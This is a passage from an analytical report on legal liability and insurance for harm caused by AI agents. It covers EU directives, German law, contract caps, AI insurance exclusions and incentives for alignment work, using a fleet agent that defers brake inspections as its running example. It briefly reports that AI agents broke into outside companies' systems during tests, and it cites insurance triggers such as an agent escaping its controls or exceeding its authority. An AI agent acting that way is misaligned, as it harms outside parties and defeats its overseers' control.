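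Parliament can ask for EU legislation, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose it. On 28 September 2022 the Commission published a less ambitious plan, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022). This was a draft directive, which each member state would have had to write into its own national law. It dealt with claims based on fault and left strict liability to a later review. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the draft covered both developers and users of AI, companies as well as individuals could claim, and national law would still have determined which losses they could recover.

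The Commission wanted to help victims get evidence. Under its proposal, if a company refused to hand over information about a high-risk system that a victim suspected of causing harm, a court could order it to do so, provided the claim was plausible and the request proportionate. According to the text reproduced by EU Monitor, if the company disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the company showed otherwise.

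The proposal also included a presumption about causation. It worked in steps, which McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, sets out for lawyers:

1. The victim proves that the defendant was at fault, or the court presumes it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must be a breach of a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The court finds it reasonably likely that the fault influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
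3. The victim proves that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the damage.

The court would then presume that the fault had caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant disproved that link. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would do so only if it thought the victim would find the link excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose the motorist proved that the carrier had carelessly failed to monitor brake wear. Under ordinary rules, the motorist would also have to show that proper monitoring would have stopped the agent from postponing this truck's inspection. The proposed presumption would have made the carrier disprove that. But at the third step, the motorist would still have had to prove the harder link, that the postponement led to the crash. On the fleet's average figures, the chance of that is only one third.

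The disclosure rule would probably not have applied. It covered high-risk systems, as defined in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety, and software that schedules repairs for a private fleet does not obviously fit any of the act's categories. The Commission also meant to exclude cases in which a person had assessed an AI system's advice and then acted on it. The carrier could have argued that the maintenance manager had assessed the deferrals by approving them, although nobody could properly assess 800 a day.

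Mindy Duffourc's broader criticism, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, is that the proposal never defined what fault means when an AI system causes harm, so it could not help a victim who could not identify anyone at fault. Duffourc's example is a medical system whose reasoning nobody can interpret. The criticism is less serious for the brake agent, because a court can examine the carrier's decision to let software postpone inspections and to leave the results unmeasured.

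### Why the Commission withdrew it

Work on the proposal stopped while the EU finished the AI Act. In September 2024 the European Parliament published a study of the proposal, requested by its legal affairs committee. According to *AI liability directive*, Parliament's official history of the file, the study recommended covering general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and discussed mixing strict liability with liability for fault. It also favoured replacing the directive with a regulation on all software, which would apply directly in every member state and so avoid 27 different national versions.

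Five months later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Its stated reason, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, was "No foreseeable agreement".

Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the proposal in Parliament, blamed industry lobbying for its withdrawal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that he warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability. Voss argued that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, whereas liability rules deal with harm that has already happened. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he also thought common rules could help businesses, which face a different liability law in each country.

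Voss's own political group disagreed. On 20 May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee voted by 32 to 15 to reject the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The proposal had few supporters. Technology trade associations had argued that the EU's new product liability rules made it unnecessary. BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, had complained in 2022 that the proposal did too little, because people harmed by AI services would still have to prove fault.

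A second study for Parliament, Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), recommended going back to strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single party answerable to the victim. The motorist would then not have to work out which of several companies to sue. But the proposal would have the same weakness as the 2020 plan if a list of high-risk systems left out agents whose individual decisions look harmless.

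The withdrawal of the AI liability proposal became official on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge it in court. In *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, Bertuzzi (2025) attributed the result mainly to the centre-right and added that progressive members stopped pushing for a challenge in order to protect their case in another lawsuit.

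The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

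These incidents are a poor guide to routine harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about who is responsible when agents cause damage during testing, before they are sold. A law written for that problem could easily fail to cover harm from an agent that does its ordinary job slightly less thoroughly than it should.

The AI Act does not settle compensation. Regulators can fine companies that break it, but the fines do not go to the people harmed, as Brando Benifei, one of the act's lead negotiators, told Jahangir. Injured people need a claim under another law, although a breach of the act may help them prove it.

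### When and where the new product rules apply

The EU did adopt the proposal that the Commission had published alongside the failed one. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It applies to products that reach the market, or that a business first uses, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

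Fleet software already on the market stays under the old rules for now. But according to the directive's recitals, the paragraphs of reasoning before its articles, a product counts as new once an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies it. A large enough update would therefore bring the fleet agent under the new rules.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. It found no sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by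 4 December.

The delay could matter to an injured person because, under EU case law, individuals generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company before their country has adopted it. A motorist in Spain would have to rely on existing Spanish law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the Spanish state for missing the deadline.

### When the agent is defective

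The directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on the carrier's computers or the carrier rents it over the internet. Information is not a product, so an e-book with dangerous advice about mushrooms would fall outside the rules, much as the mushroom encyclopedia did in California. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If the integrator built its product on such a model, the motorist could sue the integrator for the model's defects but not the model's developers.

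A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but it looks to the expectations of the public at large, so it matters less that trucking companies are the only customers. The motorist could argue that the public expects software in charge of brake inspections to give some weight to the people a truck might hit. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm.

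They also state that warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes reasonable misuse, such as lapses in concentration. So the integrator could not protect itself by instructing managers in a manual to read every deferral.

It is harder to say whether the added risk is large enough to make the agent defective. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a product can be defective if it belongs to a series with an abnormally high risk of failure, even if nobody has found a fault in that particular unit. This helps the motorist, since every copy of the agent follows the same design. But the integrator could argue that one extra crash in 100,000 deferrals is not an abnormally high risk. Under the directive, the existence of a better product is also not enough to prove a defect, so it would help the motorist to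 show that this software already had the data to identify dangerous deferrals.

### Who pays, and which defences remain

The integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the fleet software. The developer is liable as the manufacturer of a component if a defect in the model made the software defective. If either company is outside the EU, the motorist can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

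Under the directive, each liable company may have to pay the whole loss and then recover part of it from the others under national law. The carrier's own carelessness would not reduce what the integrator owes the motorist. The integrator could therefore owe the full $5 million, rather than the third it would owe if the loss were split as in the Florida Tesla verdict.

The developer's best defence is that the fault lay in the design of the integrator's product or in the integrator's instructions. As under the American rule for component suppliers, this defence would probably succeed if the model was sound and only followed a badly chosen objective.

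A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Even in states that keep the defence, it would help the integrator little, because the danger of late brake inspections is well known.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software or updates within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for rented software usually means as long as anyone uses it.

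Using a scheduling agent does not by itself make the carrier liable as a manufacturer, but writing its own would seem to. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its rules cover a business's first use of a product that was never on the market. Januschewsky tells small businesses that using software internally does not make them manufacturers. That is sensible advice for software they have bought, but it looks doubtful for software they have built themselves.

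A carrier could also become a manufacturer by substantially changing a product outside the original maker's control and then putting it to use. Choosing "minimise cost" from the integrator's own menu would hardly count as such a change, but connecting a general office assistant to the workshop and letting it postpone brake inspections might, if the assistant's maker had not foreseen that use.

### How the new presumptions affect the one-in-three problem

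Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the integrator or the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the company to present complex material in a form people can understand. This is a large change in countries where each side mostly relies on its own documents. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty to disclose goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to Reed Smith.

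However, the directive's disclosure duty applies only to the parties to a product claim. If the motorist sues only the integrator, the directive does not require the carrier to hand over its brake measurements, though national law might.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but can rely on several presumptions:

| What the motorist shows | What the court presumes |
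|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this risk | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

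If the motorist proves that the agent was defective, a presumption of causation could change the result of the case. A crash after brake failure is the kind of damage one would expect from an agent that wrongly postpones brake inspections. If the court agreed, the integrator would have to prove that the deferral did not cause this crash.

The integrator would then rely on the same statistics that caused the motorist's claim to fail in the United States, a two-thirds chance that the crash would have happened anyway. The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal has to be. In Germany, a party rebutting a statutory presumption must prove the opposite, and judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a two-thirds chance would probably not be enough. In Ireland, where civil courts ask what is more likely than not, it might be. The same crash could therefore lead to full compensation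 in one country and none in the other, even though the directive is meant to make their laws uniform.

If German courts took that view, the integrator could have to pay for all six crashes, although its design added only two. But it would have a good argument that the presumption doesn't apply, because the recitals describe damage that a defect typically causes, judging mainly by similar cases, and most brake failures after a deferral have another cause. No court has yet decided how literally to read that wording.

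The presumption for excessively difficult cases seems less useful. The recitals mention machine learning and do not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works. But the claimant must still show that the causal link is likely, and one third is low for that. A motorist hit by a loaded truck in the mountains would have a much better chance, because the earlier estimate for that case was 62 percent. The company could also argue that measuring worn brakes is ordinary engineering and requires no understanding of AI.

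### Suing the carrier in Germany

In Germany, the motorist could recover from the carrier without proving a defect or carelessness. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable for deaths, injuries and property damage that occur in its operation. The keeper is usually whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, which here is the carrier. The carrier's main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster, and worn brakes do not qualify.

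If the motorist was also driving, the court may divide the loss according to how much each vehicle contributed to the accident. Under the act, a keeper does not have to pay in such cases if the accident was unavoidable, unless a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment caused it.

Keeper liability removes the one-in-three problem because the carrier is liable as the truck's keeper, whether or not the deferral caused the crash. It is therefore liable for all six crashes, so postponing inspections would cost it more than it saves. A duty to keep brakes safe that allowed no excuses would give it the same incentive.

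The act limits compensation for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, however many people are hurt. Serious crashes can cost more than that. If the limit brought the carrier's average payment below $4 million per crash, postponing inspections would become profitable again.

A badly injured motorist could claim the rest from the carrier under the general fault rule in section 823 of the German Civil Code, which has no such limit but requires proof of carelessness and causation. The motorist could also claim against the integrator, because the product directive does not allow national law to cap a manufacturer's liability.

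### Harm with only the deployer to blame

Many routine decisions do not involve a vehicle or a defective product. Suppose a German property company uses an agent to schedule the crews that clear ice from its pavements, and tells it to avoid overtime. On a frosty morning the agent sends two crews instead of three, and a pedestrian slips where the third would have spread grit. If the agent ignored a frost forecast it was supposed to use, the pedestrian might have a claim against its maker. But if it correctly followed the company's instruction, the software is probably not defective, and only the company is to blame.

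The pedestrian would have to prove that the company was at fault. German law already offers some help. Property owners often have a duty to clear ice, and courts may infer that a breach caused a fall if the fall happened during the hours when the pavement should have been safe. This supports Duffourc's view that national courts can adapt fault law to AI without new European rules. But judges have dealt with icy pavements for generations, which isn't true of most other things a company might let an agent schedule.

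German employers are also liable for harm their workers wrongfully cause, but they can avoid liability by proving that they chose and supervised those workers with care. This rule is more lenient than *respondeat superior* in the United States, and it was written for human workers. The pedestrian would do better to argue that the company organised its ice-clearing badly.

The withdrawn directive might have helped a little with evidence. German courts can order a company to produce documents, but the claimant generally has to identify them fairly precisely, which is difficult when nobody outside the company knows what the agent recorded. The directive's disclosure rule would have covered the scheduling agent only if it was high-risk. The AI Act classifies some systems that assign work based on employees' behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, so the agent might have qualified if it ranked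 workers by speed, but probably not if it only counted crews.

Other victims have no claim under the new product rules because the rules don't cover their type of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. The motorist could claim for a family car, even one sometimes used for work, but not for a van used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

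| Routine decision and harm | Claim against the software's maker | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| A fleet agent postpones a brake inspection and a motorist is hurt | Yes, if the agent was defective | Keeper liability against the carrier in Germany |
| A scheduling agent follows instructions to save on staff and a pedestrian falls | Probably none | Fault claim against the deployer |
| A freight broker's agent picks a dangerous carrier and its truck hits someone | Possibly, if the agent mishandled safety data | Keeper liability against the carrier in Germany, fault claim against the broker |
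| A coding agent deletes a company's customer records | None, because the data are professional | Contract or national fault law |
| A screening agent wrongly rejects a job applicant | None for discrimination alone | Discrimination law |

Neither PocketOS nor the rental firms that depended on it would therefore have had a product claim under the directive if PocketOS had permanently lost its database. The withdrawn proposal would have let companies use its presumptions for any loss that national law already covered. A business harmed by somebody else's agent now has to rely on its contracts or prove fault under the applicable national law.

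## How do contracts, insurance and insolvency change who pays?

A court can order the carrier to pay the motorist $5 million, but that order only settles who pays first. The carrier may recover some of the money from the integrator or an insurer. If the carrier is insolvent, the motorist may have to collect from somebody else or go unpaid. These later steps determine who bears the loss, and therefore who has a financial reason to prevent the next crash.

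### When two companies owe the same money

Suppose a jury puts 67 percent of the fault on the carrier and 33 percent on the integrator, the same split as in the Florida Tesla verdict. Under the traditional American rule of joint and several liability, the motorist can collect the whole $5 million from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then seek the excess from the other through a claim for contribution. If one company can't pay its share, the other bears the loss instead of the motorist.

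Many states have cut the rule back, because it can make a company with a small share of the fault pay for everything. Florida has largely abolished it. In Texas, generally only a defendant more than 50 percent responsible can owe the full amount. California keeps the rule for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but divides compensation for pain and suffering by fault. If $3 million of the motorist's loss is economic, the results are as follows:

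| Rule | Most the carrier can owe | Most the integrator can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional rule | $5 million | $5 million |
| California | $4.34 million | $3.66 million |
| Texas | $5 million | $1.65 million |
| Florida | $3.35 million | $1.65 million |

The last column is also the most the motorist could recover if the carrier had no money and no insurance.

### Caps and indemnities in AI contracts

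Companies can use contracts to change how they split liability between themselves. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a certain kind of claim.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business customers' use of its models through its API. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability, with some exceptions, to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months." They also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI's contract also caps liability, with exceptions that ConductAtlas lists as gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's own bills.

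Caps like these are common in software contracts, and there is a reasonable argument for them. A developer selling a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write slogans or schedule brake inspections, but the customer does and can buy insurance to match. American courts usually enforce caps between businesses for ordinary carelessness. They are less willing to enforce them for deliberate harm, and the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury.

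In the brake example, suppose the carrier pays the integrator $600,000 a year for the fleet software, or $60 per truck, and their contract has a cap of the same kind. The motorist collects the full $5 million from the carrier. The carrier then seeks the integrator's 33 percent share, or $1.65 million, but the cap limits recovery to $600,000. The carrier bears $4.4 million of the loss instead of $3.35 million.

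The carrier would probably recover nothing from the integrator for a second crash in the same year, because a cap on total liability doesn't reset with each accident. Over a year with six crashes, the carrier could pay $30 million and recover $600,000, or 2 percent. The integrator faces the same kind of limit when it seeks to recover from the developer. If it pays the developer $300,000 a year for the model, it can recover at most that amount, even if the model caused every crash.

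The contract between the carrier and the integrator does not bind the motorist, who did not sign it. If the motorist sues the integrator directly and wins, the integrator therefore owes its full $1.65 million share. But the contract may require the carrier to indemnify the integrator against claims arising from the carrier's use of the software. The carrier would then reimburse the integrator and bear the whole $5 million.

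The indemnities that developers advertise do not help much with a crash victim's claim, because they cover claims that a model's output infringed somebody's intellectual property. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others began offering paying customers this protection around the end of 2023. A large carrier might negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity for injuries, but a small one will usually have to accept the standard terms. Some proposed laws would void certain liability waivers, but most such clauses remain enforceable.

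### Compulsory truck insurance

In practice, an insurer would probably pay first. Section 387.9 of the federal trucking rules requires interstate carriers that haul ordinary freight for hire in heavy trucks to have at least $750,000 of liability cover, and carriers of the most dangerous cargoes to have at least $5 million. The $750,000 minimum took full effect in 1985, and consumer prices have roughly tripled since.

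The minimum insurance cover would pay for 15 percent of the motorist's loss. It is less than 2 percent of the $44.1 million award against New Prime and less than 0.2 percent of the $604 million verdict against C.H. Robinson. A carrier with 10,000 trucks would normally have far more cover than the minimum, or enough assets to pay most claims itself. The minimum matters more for the small firms that make up most of the industry.

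Federal rules protect the public against gaps in a carrier's policy. Insurers must attach a standard endorsement, form MCS-90. Under it, the insurer must pay a judgment for negligent operation, maintenance or use of the truck, up to the required minimum, even if the policy excludes the claim. The insurer can then demand the money back from the carrier. So if a truck insurer excluded accidents caused by AI, the motorist could still expect the first $750,000, provided a court had found the carrier negligent.

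### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" with the hacking losses that insurers ended up covering twenty years ago. Insurers worry that one mistake can repeat itself. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line could pass a run of faulty goods and produce thousands of identical claims. The law is also unsettled. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents. Insurers will struggle to set a price if they can't predict the number of claims or their outcome.

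The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover under a general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes it only for personal and advertising injury.
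- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under a products liability policy.

All three define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model has that ability, even if the output that leads to a crash is only a new maintenance date. An older scheduling program that calculates dates without generating text could make the same deferrals, but it might fall outside the definition and still be insured. The carrier's or integrator's lawyers would argue that the injury arose from worn brakes, not from generative AI. Many American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so that argument may well fail.

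The exclusions affect the parties differently. A standard general liability policy already excludes crashes involving the insured's own trucks, because a separate commercial auto policy covers them. The new forms don't amend that auto policy, so the carrier should still be covered for the crash. The integrator is more exposed, because Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, applies to the kind of policy that would pay for an injury caused by its product. The German property company that sent out too few crews to clear ice could also lose cover if it were American and its policy contained CG 40 47. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's warning to clients, lists scheduling among the everyday uses of AI that could leave a gap in cover.

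Some insurers go further. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (quoted in Jones Day, 2026), which would also cover the older scheduling program.

It is less clear how many policies now contain such exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the standard forms immediately. Testudo sells cover to companies that lose it elsewhere, so his forecast deserves some caution. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) does quote an industry source who describes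 an "AI exclusion boom" that the standard forms set off.

### New policies for AI agents

Other insurers are starting to sell the cover that these exclusions remove. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, including for autonomous agents. Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy may pay for bodily injury resulting from "an autonomous digital action", which comes close to describing the brake deferral.

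However, Cowbell's policy pays only after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, escaping its controls or producing unsafe output. The fleet agent had authority to defer inspections, the manager approved each deferral, and no control failed. To claim, the carrier would have to argue that a deferral adding a 1-in-100,000 risk was an unsafe output. The examples in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) are much more conspicuous: one agent pays suppliers twice, another gets stuck in a loop and runs up charges, and a third files tax returns at outdated rates. Policies designed for agents that malfunction or exceed their authority could easily fail to cover harm from agents that do what their owners asked.

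The integrator may also find it hard to replace its lost cover. Testudo designed its policy for companies that use somebody else's generative AI. It declined to insure developers, or companies that adapt a model for a specific application, because, it said, technology suppliers already have cover for professional errors. But that cover is of little use if it contains an exclusion like Berkley's.

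### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains why a company takes too little care when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $1 million can lose only $1 million, even if a crash causes $5 million in harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the crash. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since much of the loss covered would otherwise fall on the victims.

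The effect on brake inspections is easy to calculate for a small carrier that would be bankrupt after one crash. Each deferral saves $40. The table gives the expected cost of a deferral to the carrier under two of the liability rules discussed earlier:

| Most the carrier can pay for a crash | It pays only for the risk it adds | It pays for every crash after a careless deferral |
|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $7.50 | $22.50 |
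| $1.5 million | $15 | $45 |
| $4 million | $40 | $120 |
| $5 million | $50 | $150 |

If the carrier pays only for the added risk, it needs more than $4 million before deferring becomes unprofitable. If it pays for every crash when it is careless and for none when it is careful, about $1.33 million is enough. This is an instance of Shavell's general result that negligence can keep a poor defendant careful at levels of wealth where strict liability fails. Negligence has this advantage only if courts detect the carelessness and the motorist can prove causation. The table leaves out the owners' wish to keep their company, which would make some of them more careful.

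Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but the present minimum of $750,000 is too low to work well here, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm above the policy limit. Suppose an insurer knew exactly how much each deferral added to the risk and raised the premium to match. Its expected loss from the deferral would be at most $22.50, so the carrier could pay that and still keep $17.50 of the $40 saving.

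### When insurers make fleets safer

Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insured company no longer pays the whole loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this problem. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which, according to Fortune (2025), combines safety standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, and sets prices that reflect how safe an agent is. The paper's conclusions are fairly qualified despite this connection.

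In Trout's model, insurance makes companies take more care only if two conditions hold. First, something must already be making them take too little care, such as an inability to pay, overconfidence or competitive pressure. Second, the insurer must influence what its customers do. It can charge risky customers more, make them pay the first part of each loss, inspect them, insist on safety measures, or refuse to insure them. Some insurers also fund safety research.

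An insurer that did this could help a great deal with postponed brake inspections. A single fleet that has six crashes a year instead of four cannot easily tell whether the difference is due to chance. But an insurer that covered 200,000 trucks whose inspections agents defer and 200,000 inspected on time would expect about 120 crashes in the first group and 80 in the second, a gap that chance would seldom produce. It could then require every fleet it insures to stop deferring inspections for heavily loaded trucks in the mountains.

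But an insurer might simply ask whether the carrier has a "human in the loop", accept the manager's bulk approvals as proof and charge every fleet the same premium. That would spread the cost of the crashes without preventing any. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, encouraging box-ticking and helping policyholders hide information. Bacudo reports that Cowbell will assess how closely a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply. Those are sensible checks, but good results would not show whether the agent's deferrals cause crashes.

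Trout expects insurers to help much less where risks are small, or where products injure the people who buy them, because customers already press companies to avoid such harm. This is only partly convincing for brake deferrals. Each deferral carries a tiny risk, but the person hurt is a stranger, and a shipper whose goods arrive on time may never hear about the crash. Insurers are also best at measuring frequent, similar losses. Trout would prefer compulsory insurance to concentrate on AI catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer for a few large developers, which would leave brake crashes to ordinary truck insurance.

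### Paying the victim first in Britain

British law spares some victims this search for the right defendant. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer is liable to the people it injures. They must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. Their own carelessness can reduce the payment. British compulsory motor insurance has no upper limit for personal injury, so the American $750,000 figure has no equivalent there.

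Section 5 then lets the insurer recover up to what it has paid from anyone else who is liable to the victim. An American insurer that pays a claim usually takes over its customer's rights, subject to any liability cap the customer agreed to in a contract with another company. The British insurer's right depends instead on what the manufacturer or software supplier owes the victim, so a cap in the vehicle owner's contract would not seem to limit it.

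The carrier's truck would not qualify, because a person was driving it and the AI only scheduled its maintenance. A legislature could extend the rule to any truck crash that involves an equipment failure. The truck's insurer would pay the motorist, then have to argue with the integrator over whether the deferral caused the crash. An insurer is better placed than an injured person to argue this, because it can afford experts and compare many similar crashes. It would still recover nothing from the integrator unless it proved that a defect caused the crash, so truck insurers might bear most of the cost and pass it on to carriers through higher premiums.

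## Do liability rules lead developers to do more alignment work?

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make an AI system pursue what its users and the public would accept, including safety aims left out of its instructions. In the brake example, it might make a model account for the danger that postponing an inspection poses to other road users, even though the carrier told it only to cut costs and keep trucks moving. A developer that expects to pay for crashes has some incentive to fund this work. The strength of that incentive depends on the liability rule and on whether something cheaper would reduce the developer's payments just as much. Nobody seems to have measured how liability affects AI developers' spending on alignment, so any answer has to rely mostly on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

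### How much care a firm chooses

Economists usually treat safety as something a firm buys. In the model that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident is p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident causes a loss L, society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises

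x + p(x) × L

Call that amount x\*. A firm that spends less than x\* saves money on care but causes more than that in expected harm.

Without liability, the firm pays for care while strangers bear the cost of accidents, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both, so its costs equal society's and it chooses the socially optimal level of care, x\*.

Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care at x\*. A firm that meets the standard pays only x\*. A firm that spends less pays for both its care and the accidents, and that total can't be lower than x\* + p(x\*) × L, because x\* minimizes the total. Meeting the standard is therefore cheaper, so the firm again chooses x\*.

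Strict liability and negligence have the same effect only if courts know a great deal. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only the harm, while under negligence it must also determine the right amount of care and how much the firm took. If courts can't observe some kind of care, they can't include it in the standard, so negligence gives a firm no reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much alignment work is also hard for courts to observe. A court can see whether a developer ran a well-known safety test, but it can hardly judge how hard the developer's researchers looked for failures that no test covers.

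The rules also reward different kinds of research. If new software cut the cost of each inspection by $20, a carrier that inspects on time would save $4 million a year under either rule. Early-warning software that detects failing brakes between inspections might prevent two of the four crashes that happen even when inspections are on time. That would save the carrier $10 million a year under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because a careful carrier does not pay for those crashes under negligence. So negligence rewards research that makes known precautions cheaper, while strict liability also rewards research into harms that nobody yet knows how to prevent, which includes a good deal of alignment research.

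*The T.J. Hooper* narrows this difference. Once the early-warning software was on sale at a reasonable price, a court could hold a carrier negligent for not buying it, just as the tug company was negligent for not supplying radios. The software's inventor could therefore expect customers under either rule. But somebody would first have to pay for the research, hoping that courts would later require the result.

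### How much of the activity a firm does

A firm also decides how many trucks to run or how many decisions to hand over to an agent. If it does something z times and gains b(z) in total, society wants to maximise

b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × L)

The firm should expand until one more use brings in only enough to cover the cost of care and the expected harm from that use. Strict liability makes the firm pay for both, so it stops there. Under negligence, a careful firm pays only for its care, so it expands too far. Shavell first developed this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

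Even when the carrier inspects every truck on time, brake failures cause $20 million of harm a year, or $2,000 per truck. A truck that earns the carrier $1,500 a year is worth keeping on the road under negligence, because a careful carrier owes nothing for that harm, but not under strict liability, where it owes the full $2,000. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding which jobs to sell its model for. If careful developers owe nothing, they have no financial reason to stay out of a market where even their best model does more harm than good.

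Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) objects to the second condition. This condition makes it especially hard to apply strict liability to agents that do routine work, because wider use increases the total harm they can do but also makes them more common. Courts seem unlikely to drop the condition soon, since Dickinson notes that tort law has mostly not moved towards strict liability.

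### What each rule would pay for

In the brake example, the value of a safer agent depends heavily on the liability rule. The table compares two improvements. One is the selective agent from the product liability example. It never defers inspections for loaded mountain trucks, so it saves $6 million a year and adds 0.4 crashes. The other is the early-warning software, used with inspections done on time.

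| Rule | Carrier's best choice with its present agent | Most it would pay a year for the selective agent | Most it would pay a year for early warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Defer and gain $8 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligence, with only fleet averages as proof of causation | Defer and gain $8 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligence, with damages in proportion to the added risk | Inspect on time | $6 million | Nothing |
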